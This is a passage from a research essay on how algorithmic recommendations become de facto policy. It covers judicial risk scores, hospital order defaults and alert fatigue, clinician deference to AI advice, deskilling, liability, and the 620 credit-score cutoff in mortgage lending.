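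The tool may also have added little to what judges knew, since they already had the criminal record in front of them. Virginia's score explained less than 2 percent of the variation in who was convicted of another felony within three years. That figure understates the score's usefulness, because the tenth of defendants rated riskiest still reoffended about 14 percentage points more often than the tenth rated safest. Stevenson and Doleac built a more sophisticated model from the same sort of records, and it did no better. One judge compared using the score to going to a psychic, and only half of the judges in a statewide survey said that they always or almost always considered it.

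The timing best fits a combination of a weak tool and fading novelty. Training and publicity led judges to look at the score in the first two years, and many then found they could manage without it. It is less clear how they could have judged its accuracy, since the form gave no probabilities and judges seldom learn what happens to the people they sentence. They may have stopped using it simply because nothing required them to continue.

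That last possibility matters most to whether a default hardens into policy. naviHealth turned its software's projection into a target for staff. Neither Kentucky nor Virginia appears to have done anything comparable with its risk recommendations. Virginia did monitor whether judges stayed within its sentencing guidelines as a whole, and in 2009 it formally added their compliance record to the reappointment process. Compliance with the guidelines has been about 80 percent since 2000, far higher than the 44 percent for the diversion recommendation on the same cover sheet. The guidelines may already have been closer to what judges wanted, and compliance didn't visibly rise after 2009. Still, judges had to give written reasons for departing from the guidelines but not for ignoring the diversion recommendation.

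Kentucky also shows that writing a recommendation into law doesn't ensure that judges follow it. Its legislature openly debated and passed such a statute, but most judges went on setting money bail. ICE, by contrast, halved releases by changing a few settings without an announcement. Formal authority seems to have mattered less than whether decision-makers faced consequences for disagreeing. Stevenson and Doleac similarly conclude that risk tools will rarely deliver a reform unless judges face a meaningful penalty for departing from the recommendations. *Judging Risk*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that the tools won't reduce mass incarceration until judges and lawmakers regulate how courts use them.

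### Would it be better if judges complied more?

Most judges would probably make more accurate decisions if they followed the risk scores. In a study of bail decisions, Angelova and colleagues found that most judges' overrides were no better than random, although the best 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges were more likely to use relevant private information and less likely to overreact to dramatic events.

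Random overrides can make an error-catch rate look impressive. Suppose a judge receives 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and overrides 60 at random. On average, the judge catches six of the ten errors, a higher rate than most of the reviewers in earlier sections achieved, but also reverses 54 of the 90 correct recommendations. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia were certainly not rubber-stamping recommendations, but their overrides alone don't show good judgement about when to depart from them.

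Predictive accuracy is a fairer standard for judges' bail decisions than for their sentences. The legal purpose of bail is to get defendants to court and protect the public in the meantime, so a judge who predicts badly fails at the task. A sentence is also supposed to reflect how much punishment someone deserves. When a Virginia judge diverts a 20-year-old with a high score, the override may look like a mistake in the data even if the judge understood the risk but thought prison was wrong.

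Stevenson and Doleac simulated full compliance with the risk scores in Virginia and found that it would have raised the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, compared with an actual rise of 4 points. According to the published abstract, strict adherence would also have reduced incarceration overall. People who care most about reducing incarceration and people who care most about young offenders could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same simulation.

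The effects on racial disparities are less certain. In the simulation, the chance of incarceration for Black defendants rose by 3.7 percentage points relative to white defendants, but the result weakened when the researchers defined compliance differently. In the courts where the tool seemed to have the most influence, Black defendants' sentences became about 17 percent longer relative to white defendants' after the tool was introduced. Black defendants' higher scores explained part of this increase, but judges in those courts were also more likely to overlook a high score when the defendant was white. More compliance would have removed that favouritism, but it would also have given more weight to scores that already put Black defendants at a disadvantage.

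A court might let only its most accurate judges override the recommendation. It would first have to identify them, which is difficult because a judge's errors are visible only among the people who were released. Even there, if a judge releases 100 people against the recommendation and a fifth of them get into trouble, chance alone could easily move that figure by four percentage points in either direction. It may be more practical to find out what private information the best judges use and share it with the others.

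## Clinical decision support: accepted defaults and ignored alerts

Judges in Kentucky and Virginia could easily ignore a risk score, and many did. In a hospital, how easily staff can ignore a recommendation depends on the design of the screen. Clinical decision support is software that gives doctors and nurses advice about a particular patient, often as a pre-filled order or an interrupting alert. A pre-filled order might be a ticked box for a blood test or a prescription that already reads "20 tablets", and a doctor who changes nothing accepts it. An interrupting alert is a box that covers the screen to warn, for example, that the patient is allergic to the drug being ordered. The doctor can dismiss the alert with a click, but following it means cancelling the order and choosing another drug.

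Doctors often accept pre-filled orders and ignore alerts. Either response can become a habit, so a hospital may have an unwritten rule to leave default orders selected or dismiss alerts.

Most of the software in this research applies fixed rules or numbers that a committee or vendor chose, without a predictive model. This makes it a cleaner test of the design, because a pre-ticked box contains no estimate about the patient. Any effect must come from the tick itself and from what doctors infer about why someone put it there.

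### What happens when a hospital changes a default

One hospital wanted doctors to check more often whether transfusions had worked. It changed the follow-up platelet count on its electronic order form from optional to preselected, and later changed it back. Olson (2015) reports in *Default settings of computerized physician order entry system order sets* that doctors ordered the count after 7.0 percent of platelet transfusions before the change, 59.4 percent while it was preselected, and 7.5 percent when it was optional again. A similar change for red-cell transfusions raised follow-up tests from 8.3 to 57.4 percent. The preselection was not binding, since about four in ten platelet transfusions still had no follow-up count.

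*Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* (Raban, Gates and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 18 hospital studies. These included nine changes to defaults, all of which changed what staff ordered. In one hospital, removing a default order for continuous heart monitoring cut its use from 79.1 to 21.3 percent of patients. Three studies that followed a default for a year or more found that its effect lasted. However, the reviewers judged only one of the 18 studies to have a low risk of bias, and that study didn't involve a default.

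A randomised trial of 490 prescribers at 36 clinics and emergency departments in the Bronx found a smaller effect (Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues, 2021, *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*). New opioid prescriptions defaulted to 10 tablets at half the sites, while the others kept their old settings, usually 30 tablets or a blank field. The new default raised the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer by 7.6 percentage points and cut the average prescription by about two tablets.

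Without the comparison sites, that estimate would have been about twice as large. At sites where the default changed, the share of small prescriptions rose 15.8 points, from 38.3 to 54.1 percent. But it also rose 7.6 points at sites where the default stayed the same, because doctors were already becoming more cautious about opioids.

Even allowing for that, the default changed opioid prescriptions much less than the ticked box changed orders for platelet counts. Doctors probably have firmer views about how much pain relief a patient needs than about whether to order a routine follow-up test. Many prescriptions were also already small, and the main measure did not count reductions that left a prescription above 10 tablets, such as from 30 to 15.

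Overall, patients at the 10-tablet sites were no more likely to need another opioid prescription within 30 days. But in an exploratory analysis, the default increased repeat prescriptions and emergency visits among patients on the more tightly controlled opioids, relative to those on other opioids. Ten tablets may have been too few for some of them. A default suits the typical patient, and patients with unusual needs depend on the prescriber to notice and change it.

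### Do doctors keep the habit after the default is gone?

These results could mean that doctors depend on the default, in which case its effect should vanish when the hospital removes it. Or the default could teach them a habit that continues without it. To tell which, a hospital can calculate how much of the effect survives removal:

(rate after removal − rate before the default) / (rate with the default − rate before the default)

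For the platelet counts, this is (7.5 − 7.0) / (59.4 − 7.0), or about 1 percent. Doctors ordered the count about eight and a half times as often while the box was ticked by default, but the default seems to have had almost no lasting effect on their ordering. The heart-monitoring result looks similar, but the same calculation would need a figure from before that default existed.

A study at a Memphis trauma hospital gives more reason to suspect a habit. In March 2018, its emergency department removed a 20-tablet default for its most common opioid, so prescribers had to enter a number. Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*, found that the average prescription fell 15 percent, from 18.2 tablets in the four months before the change to 15.4 in the four months after.

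The reduction varied by department and role. Senior emergency doctors, emergency trainees and senior surgeons each cut about five tablets per prescription, and emergency nurse practitioners and physician assistants cut about six. Surgical trainees, and surgical nurse practitioners and physician assistants, cut less than a third of a tablet. Lord and colleagues suspect that the old default still influenced these two groups, since senior surgeons treated similar patients and did cut back.

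That is plausible, but trainees may have been treating more painful injuries or following what colleagues had taught them. The study didn't measure pain or injury severity. It also had no comparison group, and the Bronx trial shows how much prescribing could fall without any change to the software.

Surgeons at the University of Michigan, by contrast, seem to have habitually accepted whatever number appeared. In October 2020, researchers there lowered the default opioid prescription from 30 doses to 12 for young people having their tonsils out, without announcing the change. They chose 12 because patients' reports suggested it would be enough for most. The share of prescriptions for exactly 12 doses rose by 45 percentage points relative to a comparison group.

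A year later, Chua, Thorne and colleagues interviewed 16 of the surgeons and trainees for *Surgeons’ Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions* (2023). None had noticed the change, including the ten who had written prescriptions for 12 doses, and several of those ten thought it had not affected them. Some described the default as a sign of the expected amount. "We're very hardwired to believe Epic," said one trainee, referring to the records software. Another assumed that people with more expertise had studied the data before choosing the number. A senior surgeon thought defaults could be a guide for busy trainees, "although not for me".

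If these surgeons had formed a habit of prescribing 30 doses, many would have typed 30 when the form offered 12. A habit of accepting the form's number shows up only when someone changes that number, whereas removing the default would reveal a habit of prescribing a particular quantity. Here the new number was better. The surgeons' behaviour gives little reason to think they would have caught a bad one, although one trainee recalled seeing defaults that were far too high.

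In the Bronx trial, the effect of the 10-tablet default grew by another 2.0 percentage points between months 6 and 18. Prescribers may have been getting used to smaller prescriptions, but the default stayed in place, so the trial can't show whether they had formed a new habit or were still relying on the default. Twenty-six prescribers worked both at sites with the new default and at sites with the old settings. Their prescriptions at the sites with the old settings would be a useful test of whether they kept the habit without the default.

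### Why doctors dismiss alerts

Doctors override more than 90 percent of drug-allergy alerts in current systems, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*. The review cites a study of two large academic medical centres where the override rate rose from 83.3 percent in 2004 to 87.6 percent in 2013.

A high override rate may be justified. Raban and colleagues cite research in which clinicians overrode between 46 and 100 percent of alerts, and in some cases every override was appropriate. The danger is alert fatigue, in which doctors who have closed many pointless alerts begin to close new ones without reading them.

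In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians describe this happening to them. At first they read the alerts and felt anxious about them. Later they recognised an alert by its appearance and clicked through it, which one clinician compared to "whack-a-mole". Some broke the habit when they changed roles or made a mistake, much as one early failure made students more careful in the spacecraft experiment.

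These accounts suggest that doctors respond less to an alert the longer they have been receiving it. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested that idea against another explanation, that doctors get too many alerts at once to sort the useful ones from the rest. The study used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, including almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 drug alerts.

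The results supported the overload explanation. Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept any given reminder for each extra one they received per visit. A clinician who accepted 20 percent of reminders at three per visit would be expected to accept 14 percent at four and about 10 percent at five. Acceptance was also lower among clinicians who saw more repeats of the same reminder for the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no detectable difference.

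Ancker and colleagues then followed six new reminders from their launch and found no pattern of decline in acceptance. This doesn't fit the simple explanation that people gradually tire of a warning. But the analysis included only 46 clinicians, who were already receiving many other reminders. If fatigue with one kind of alert spreads to others, acceptance of a new reminder could start low and have less room to fall.

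The randomised study *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012) followed 178 physicians who received alerts about patients who might qualify for a clinical trial. Their response rate fell steadily over 36 weeks but was still between 30 and 40 percent at the end. Responding meant extra work for a research project, so physicians may have lost interest faster than they would with warnings about a patient's safety.

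*Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports that 76 percent of surveyed physicians found alerts helpful, but 81 percent felt overwhelmed by the number and 55 percent admitted dismissing them unread. The hospital in the study tested the alerts' effect by removing two non-critical types, about 13,000 alerts a month. Prescribing did not change significantly, so these alerts had apparently had little influence. By contrast, orders fell sharply when the other hospital unticked the platelet-count box, because doctors had been following the tick without much thought.

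### What the research shows about use over time

*A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant review of how clinicians' use of these systems changes. It groups 67 hospital studies by how long after a system's launch the researchers collected their data, and lists what helped or hindered the system's use. It doesn't count how many studies found rising, falling or stable use.

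Most of the studies could not have measured a trend. Only five papers reported results from more than one period, and none had set out to track change. Almost half the studies took place within six months of launch. About half used surveys, while only 19 percent analysed records from the system itself. Newton and colleagues judged that 32 of the 67 met all five of their quality criteria and 16 met two or fewer. They also excluded 196 otherwise eligible papers because they did not report how long the system had been in use.

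These studies give some evidence that clinicians do not grow more complacent over time. Clinicians rarely raised worries about faulty data until 7 to 12 months after launch, when they understood the systems better. Studies from two to five years after launch often described clinicians combining the advice with their own judgement and rejecting it when the two conflicted. In one study of chemotherapy prescribing, staff became more "watchful" of the software's automatic behaviour as they used it more.

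Only six studies covered the period from two to five years, and all six involved systems based on rules or fixed calculations, not machine learning. They also took place in different hospitals from the early studies. Clinicians who say they use their judgement may be right, but the heart-sound trial showed how easily people can miss a change in a system's reliability.

Another of the review's findings fits the theory of hardening better. After the first year, clinicians seldom mentioned a system's benefits or harms. Newton and colleagues suggest that the software may have become so ordinary that people stopped noticing what it did, though researchers may just have stopped asking. None of the studies examined how new staff took up a system already in place, so the question De-Arteaga and colleagues raised about people hired after a tool arrives remains open.

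Clinical advice also often goes unused, so it never gets the chance to harden into policy. Newton and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which clinicians used decision support only 34.2 percent of the time it was available. For many hospitals, staff ignoring the software altogether is a more immediate problem than its defaults becoming policy.

### Acceptance of AI advice

Few studies seem to track month by month how clinicians respond to an AI tool in everyday use. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025) did so in *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, which followed MedGuard, a machine-learning system at a hospital in Taichung, Taiwan, through 2023. When a doctor prescribed a drug that didn't match any diagnosis in the patient's record, MedGuard displayed an alert and suggested a diagnosis that would explain the prescription.

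MedGuard flagged only 2.3 percent of prescriptions, far fewer than a typical alert system would. Doctors accepted at least one suggestion in 72 percent of flagged prescriptions at the start of the year, but that figure fell to 51 percent and levelled off from September. The decline looks like alert fatigue or doctors learning which suggestions to reject.

The overall acceptance rate could also have fallen without any doctor changing their behaviour. The number of physicians using MedGuard rose from 17 early in the year to 44 by December, and acceptance ranged from 97 percent in ophthalmology to zero in rheumatology. If the first users accepted 72 percent of suggestions all year, while later arrivals accepted 30 percent and received half the alerts, the overall rate would fall to 51 percent. The analysis of monthly trends adjusted for patients' age and sex but not for which doctors were using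 the system. At least one author was affiliated with MedGuard's developer.

Acceptance here often meant adding a missing diagnosis to the record, such as hypertension for a patient already taking a blood-pressure drug. This takes less effort than changing the treatment, which may help explain why doctors accepted so many more of these alerts than ordinary drug warnings. The study didn't measure how many wrong suggestions doctors caught.

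To help separate useful corrections from automation bias, a clinic could record what clinicians had decided before they saw the advice. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, has kept records of this kind for its tool AI Consult. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes cases that included the clinician's notes before using the tool, the tool's response and the final notes. Someone would still need to judge independently which version was right.

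An AI-written draft is a kind of pre-filled order. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors answered patients' questions on their own or with help from a language model. Most of those who started with the model's draft made minimal edits, and their answers became more alike. Some worried that the drafts were shaping their judgement. The doctors often tried to shorten the drafts, so they were not ignoring the text, but a doctor can shorten a draft without questioning its medical content.

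Experiments can measure errors more directly, though they can't show what happens after months of use. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and nine physicians each reviewed 21 fictional cases with AI recommendations. The recommendation was wrong in 11 of the cases. Participants learned after every case whether it had been correct, but they still accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected about 16 percent of the right ones. Their trust fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale over the series, and the decline appeared in only one of the two sets of cases.

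Senior specialists may be harder to persuade. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made diagnoses from images of the ear, then saw an AI's recommendation and could change their answers. When clinicians initially disagreed with the AI, professors accepted its recommendation 66 percent of the time, senior trainees 84 percent, and junior trainees 80 percent.

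But in that study deference usually helped. Clinicians who accepted the AI's recommendation after a disagreement were right 96 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for those who rejected it. With AI support, clinicians corrected 384 initial errors and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses. Only 13 of those 46 began with a disagreement with the AI, so automation bias in the strict sense was rare. A hospital that saw only the high acceptance rate might have mistaken good use of advice for rubber-stamping.

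### Loss of skill

Clinicians who accept advice for good reasons may still lose the ability to manage without it, which researchers call deskilling. Deskilling could lock a recommendation in place, because a doctor who is worse at the task is less likely to spot the software's errors and has more reason to defer to it.

The best-known clinical evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software marks possible growths on the video as the doctor examines the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared procedures done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of these procedures before the introduction and 22.4 percent after.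 The 19 doctors were all experienced, so the drop wasn't due to trainees failing to learn.

A drop of six percentage points matters because finding and removing adenomas prevents cancer. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and the centres were doing more colonoscopies in the second, so haste or tiredness could explain part of the drop. Three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have become less vigilant when the software was off, which would probably be easier to reverse. A trial like the one Wang and Baiocchi propose would supply the missing comparison group.

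### Liability

A doctor who is confident the software is wrong may still hesitate to disagree with it for fear of a lawsuit. In the *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked members of the public to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had detected the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too.

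An AI warning could change what a radiologist does with an ambiguous scan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that missing a cancer normally does the radiologist 50 times as much harm as ordering a follow-up scan. Ordering one is then worthwhile if the chance of cancer is above 2 percent. If the radiologist expects a miss after ignoring an AI warning to do 70 times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 1.4 percent. The radiologist now orders scans for patients whose chance of cancer is between 1.4 and 2 percent, even though the warning hasn't changed the radiologist's estimate of that chance. Albright's model of blame in bail decisions works in much the same way.

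In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults a story in which a doctor received AI advice about a drug dose and the patient was harmed. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice when it recommended standard care, but rejecting unusual advice in favour of standard care gave no similar protection. Liability may therefore push doctors most strongly towards AI advice that matches standard care.

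Participants in both experiments read short descriptions and did not hear expert witnesses or deliberate as a jury would. The studies also measured how people judge doctors, not whether doctors change their decisions in response. Doctors' responses to alerts give some reason to doubt that fear of liability is enough to make them follow advice. They could expect a lawyer to ask about a drug warning they had dismissed, yet the clinicians in Ancker and colleagues' study accepted fewer than 1 percent of the drug warnings they received.

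## Credit scoring: how a score cutoff became a market-wide rule

In 1995 Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from American lenders, advised them to look more carefully at applicants with credit scores below 620. By the early 2000s, lenders were making about twice as many of some kinds of loan to people just above 620 as to people just below it. No law required this, and many of the loans were ones that Freddie Mac would never buy.

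### From a score to a decision

The best-known American credit score, FICO, runs from 300 to 850. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of a bank examiners' manual whose text dates from 2007, explains that the score ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt in the next 24 months. Some lenders turn that ranking into decisions with a single cutoff. Others use two, and their software approves everyone above the upper score, declines everyone below the lower one and refers the rest to an analyst.

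The right cutoff depends on how much a bank earns from good accounts and loses on bad ones. Suppose a good account earns $100 and a bad one loses $4,000, so the bank breaks even at 40 good accounts for each bad one. *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, describes a hypothetical model with 60 good accounts per bad one at a score of 200. In the example, the market then changes and the ratio falls to 30. With the assumed figures of $100 and $4,000, the bank used to make $2,000 on every 61 customers at that score and now loses $1,000 on every 31. The model still ranks people correctly, but a bank that keeps its cutoff at 200 out of habit loses money on the customers at the cutoff.

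Lenders distinguish two kinds of override. In a high-side override, staff decline someone who scored above the cutoff, perhaps because of a recent bankruptcy. In a low-side override, they approve someone who scored below it, perhaps because the applicant keeps large deposits at the bank. The OCC's 1997 guidance defined each rate as a share of the applicants on that side of the cutoff. If 800 of 1,000 applicants score above the cutoff and staff decline 16 of them, the high-side rate is 2 percent. If staff approve 20 of the 200 below it, the low-side rate is 10 percent. The overall override rate is 3.6 percent, which hides the fivefold difference between the two.

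Referring a band of cases to staff can also hide disagreement with the score. The OCC described banks that sent everyone scoring between 190 and 210 to an analyst and left those applicants out of their override figures. It called this inappropriate and recommended treating 210 as the cutoff, so that approving someone at 200 would count as a low-side override. ICE's figures had the same gap, because supervisors could not override the program when it left the decision to them.

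### How 620 spread

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages and bundle most of them into securities for investors, a process called securitisation. Lenders have to follow the two companies' guidelines to sell them loans. According to The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis*, the companies released research in the 1990s that linked about half of all defaults to borrowers with credit scores below 620.

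In 1995, Freddie Mac advised lenders to use credit scores to decide how closely to review each application. Applicants above 660 got a basic review, those between 620 and 660 a fuller one, and those below 620 a cautious one. Freddie Mac told lenders to treat a score below 620 as a strong warning, but they could still approve the loan if they found good reasons for the applicant's past credit problems. Fannie Mae issued similar guidance, and both companies built credit scores into the underwriting software they supplied to lenders.

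*Securitization and moral hazard* (Bubb and Kaufman, 2014) traces the cutoffs at 620 and 660 to these guidelines. In its account, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac enforced the cutoffs through software, contracts and monitoring. A lender that ignored the guidelines risked being unable to sell the loan, or having to buy it back later.

The 620 cutoff then spread to subprime loans, which went to riskier borrowers and which lenders mostly sold to private investors. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, also start from the 1990s guidelines, which used 620 to set how carefully lenders should review a loan file, but they argue that investors adopted it as a rule of thumb for which loans to buy.

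In December 2009, after the housing crash, Fannie Mae raised the minimum score in its software, Desktop Underwriter, from 580 to 620. This created a formal floor at a number lenders had treated as special for more than a decade.

### Why one point made so much difference

An applicant with a score of 619 is about as likely to repay as one with 620, so differences between borrowers can't explain the jump in lending. Bubb and Kaufman attribute the jump to the fixed cost of screening. Phoning an employer or asking about a missed payment costs much the same for every applicant, but it saves more money among groups where defaults are common. A lender therefore does best to investigate everyone below some score and approve those above it without these checks.

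Suppose an investigation costs $800 per applicant, counting staff time and the profit lost on good borrowers it turns away. It catches 40 percent of the people who would default, and each of them would have cost the lender $20,000. These numbers are invented. If a share *b* of applicants would default, investigating is worthwhile when

0.4 × *b* × $20,000 > $800

which means whenever *b* is above 10 percent. Say it is 10.1 percent at a score of 619 and 9.9 percent at 620. The lender approves all 1,000 applicants at 620, and 99 of them default. At 619 it investigates, and turns away 40 of the 101 who would have defaulted along with, say, 270 of the 899 who would have repaid. That leaves 690 loans, of which 61 go bad.

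The lender makes 45 percent more loans at 620 than at 619, although the applicants are nearly the same. Its default rate is also higher on the supposedly safer side of the cutoff, at 9.9 percent against 8.8 percent, because nobody looked closely at those files.

A cutoff can therefore make sense for a single lender, but it is harder to explain why so many lenders chose the same one. If the investigation cost $1,000, the break-even default rate would be 12.5 percent and the cutoff should be at a lower score. Lenders' costs and losses surely differed, so if each had calculated its own cutoff, the cutoffs should have varied. The cluster at 620 suggests that many lenders took the number from the guidelines without doing the calculation.

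### Investors' rule or lenders' rule?

The two groups of economists first argued about the financial crisis. If lenders grew careless because they could sell their loans, securitisation was partly to blame for the defaults that followed. The cutoff at 620 looked like a natural experiment that could test this.

Keys and colleagues compared securitised subprime mortgages from 2001 to 2006 on either side of a credit score of 620. Among loans with little documentation of the borrower's income, they found about twice as many just above the cutoff as just below it, and the loans above it defaulted around 10 to 25 percent more often. They argue that investors bought loans above 620 more readily, so lenders had less reason to collect "soft" information, such as whether a borrower's job was secure. Below 620, a lender might have to keep the loan, so it took more care.

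Keys and colleagues also considered other explanations, including the possibility that lenders had chosen the cutoff for reasons unrelated to securitisation, and concluded that these did not fit. The pattern appeared only in loans where soft information mattered, as their theory predicts. But their main data covered loans that lenders had already sold. A doubling in the number of these loans above 620 could mean that lenders sold a larger share of the loans they made there, or only that they made more loans and sold the same share.

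Bubb and Kaufman tested this with data that included loans lenders had kept. Their main sample was conforming loans, which are small enough for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac to buy. The number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620, but the share of loans that lenders sold did not. Lenders evidently screened less above 620 even where a score above the cutoff did not make a loan more likely to be sold. Bubb and Kaufman conclude that lenders had adopted the cutoff themselves in response to the guidelines, and that the jump in defaults does not show whether securitisation made them careless.

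Keys and colleagues replied that this analysis wrongly pooled loans sold to private investors with loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and that investors had used the 620 rule only for low-documentation loans. Bubb and Kaufman maintained their position in another paper in 2011. Keys and colleagues then shifted some of their argument from whether a loan sold to how fast it sold. *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012) compared prime and subprime loans, including ones that banks had kept, and reported that both the rate of securitisation and the time it took affected screening of low-documentation subprime loans. Speed could matter even if lenders eventually sold the same share of loans on both sides of the cutoff, because a lender bears the risk of default while it waits for a buyer.

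The two sides may each be right about a different part of the market. For conforming loans, Bubb and Kaufman's result is hard to reconcile with a rule that worked only through investors. For low-documentation subprime loans, the case that investors' preferences mattered is much stronger. The dispute matters less for the question of how advice hardens, because both accounts begin with the same guidelines. They differ on whether lenders followed the cutoff because it had become standard practice or because the investors who bought their loans followed it.

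### What happened when Fannie Mae dropped the minimum

If lenders had come to believe in 620 for its own sake, they should keep using it after the official minimum disappears. This became testable when Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025), issued on 5 November, removed the minimum credit score for loans that go through Desktop Underwriter. The law firm Orrick's *Fannie Mae updates Selling Guide, removes minimum credit score* (2025) explains that single borrowers had previously needed a score of 620 and joint borrowers an average median score of 620. For applications created from 16 November, eligibility depends on the software's own analysis of risk factors. Freddie Mac had already made a similar change, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae Ending Its Hard 620 Score Cutoff*.

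The practical effect may be small. MPA's *Fannie Mae scraps minimum credit score for DU loans* reports that Bill Pulte, the federal housing regulator, called the change a "big deal for consumers" but a "small or nothing deal for underwriting". The software can still turn down someone with a low score if the rest of the application is weak. National Mortgage News' *Fannie Mae updates credit score language in DU update* describes the replacement as a minimum credit risk standard that the software evaluates. An applicant with a score of 619 used to know exactly why they were turned down. The new standard may well be more accurate, but applicants can't check themselves against it before they apply.

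At least one large buyer of mortgages immediately followed Fannie Mae in dropping the minimum score. In *Fannie Mae Minimum Credit Score Updates*, Pennymac told the lenders it buys from that it would no longer require one on standard Fannie Mae loans, although it kept some conditions of its own. Pennymac seems to have been copying Fannie Mae's setting rather than acting out of entrenched habit. But it is a weak test of whether companies believed in the cutoff, since a firm that buys loans to Fannie Mae's specifications has little reason to form its own view. A lender that keeps its loans, or a mortgage insurer, would be a better test.

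A researcher could find out whether lenders have adopted the 620 cutoff as their own rule by counting loans at each score before and after 16 November 2025. If the jump at 620 disappeared within a few months, the official minimum had been causing it, but if it persisted, lenders were applying the cutoff themselves. The comparison would have to account for people who never apply because they still believe they need 620, since their absence and lenders' refusals would both reduce the number of loans below that score. No such study seems to have appeared yet.

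Lenders have another reason to follow the software. When they sell a loan to Fannie Mae, they promise that certain facts about it are true, and Fannie Mae can hold them responsible if those facts are false. The Day 1 Certainty programme releases them from some of these promises, and the November announcement extended it to certain debts that the borrower had not disclosed. A lender that follows the approved process can therefore pass some of the cost of a mistake to Fannie Mae, much as judges in Kentucky may have passed some of the blame for a bad release to the legislature.

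### How banks limit overrides

Banks have long limited overrides of credit scores, whereas hospitals seldom count an ignored alert against a doctor. In its 1997 guidance, the OCC told banks to set a maximum override rate, record the reason for each override and track how the resulting loans performed. It recognised three kinds of override: informational overrides, which rest on facts the model lacked; policy overrides, which follow a special rule; and intuitive overrides, which come from what the OCC called "gut feeling". Banks were to phase out any overrides they could not show were effective.

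One reason for these limits is that a cutoff stops working if staff ignore it. The FDIC warns that a high volume of overrides is "equivalent to having no cut-off score" and makes it difficult to judge whether the scoring system works. Another reason is that loan officers can use overrides to discriminate, for example by approving white applicants below the cutoff while declining Black applicants with the same scores. OCC examiners looked for this by comparing applicants approved through overrides with declined applicants from protected groups who had similar scores.

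Some bankers thought there was a specific limit. A reader asked the trade site BankersOnline whether examiners investigated any lender that overrode more than 10 percent of its scores. The site replied, in an undated answer, that this was "more or less right", although the figure was only the "word on the street" and did not appear in any examination procedure. This is hearsay about the regulator, but any bank that kept its overrides under 10 percent because of it was following a limit that nobody had formally set.

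The FDIC also tells examiners to watch for too few exceptions. Its *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024), another chapter with text from 2007, lists "extremely low or non-existent exception volumes" among its warning signs. The agency is concerned that a bank's policy may be too vague for anything to count as an exception. This is a different problem from rubber-stamping, but an examiner who followed up the warning might find either.

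In April 2026 the three main federal bank regulators rewrote their guidance on models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the 1997 guidance and more general guidance from 2011. The 2011 guidance had told banks to analyse overrides and treat a high rate as a possible sign that the model needed revision. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) sets out the new text, which does not mention overrides in its discussion of how banks should use and monitor models. The regulators expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. The guidance is not enforceable, so examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

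The regulators kept some limits on overrides. The OCC's *Retail Lending*, a handbook for examiners, treats overrides as policy exceptions. Banks typically cap the number or dollar amount of exceptions each month, and under the handbook, their boards should receive regular reports. Neither the April bulletin nor the OCC's *Credit Risk* (2026), which replaced several other lending documents in June, lists this handbook among the documents it withdraws.

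The handbook suggests that managers may enforce the policy more strictly if exceptions perform worse than expected, and may consider changing it if exceptions perform better. In principle, this lets staff correct the model, but mainly through low-side overrides (approvals of applicants who score below the cutoff), because applicants whom staff decline leave no repayment record. The OCC notes that simpler community banks generally track only low-side overrides. Managers at these banks therefore get regular reports on staff who were too generous, but few or none on staff who were too strict.

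### Does discretion improve lending?

A cap on overrides makes sense if most overrides are mistakes. In *Machine plus man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) tested whether lenders could improve on a model if the software made it easier to disagree with it. The lenders gave trade credit, which lets business customers pay for goods after receiving them, and used an outside company's machine-generated scores to help set each customer's credit limit. The researchers worked with that company to give a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider for building their own judgement into the score.

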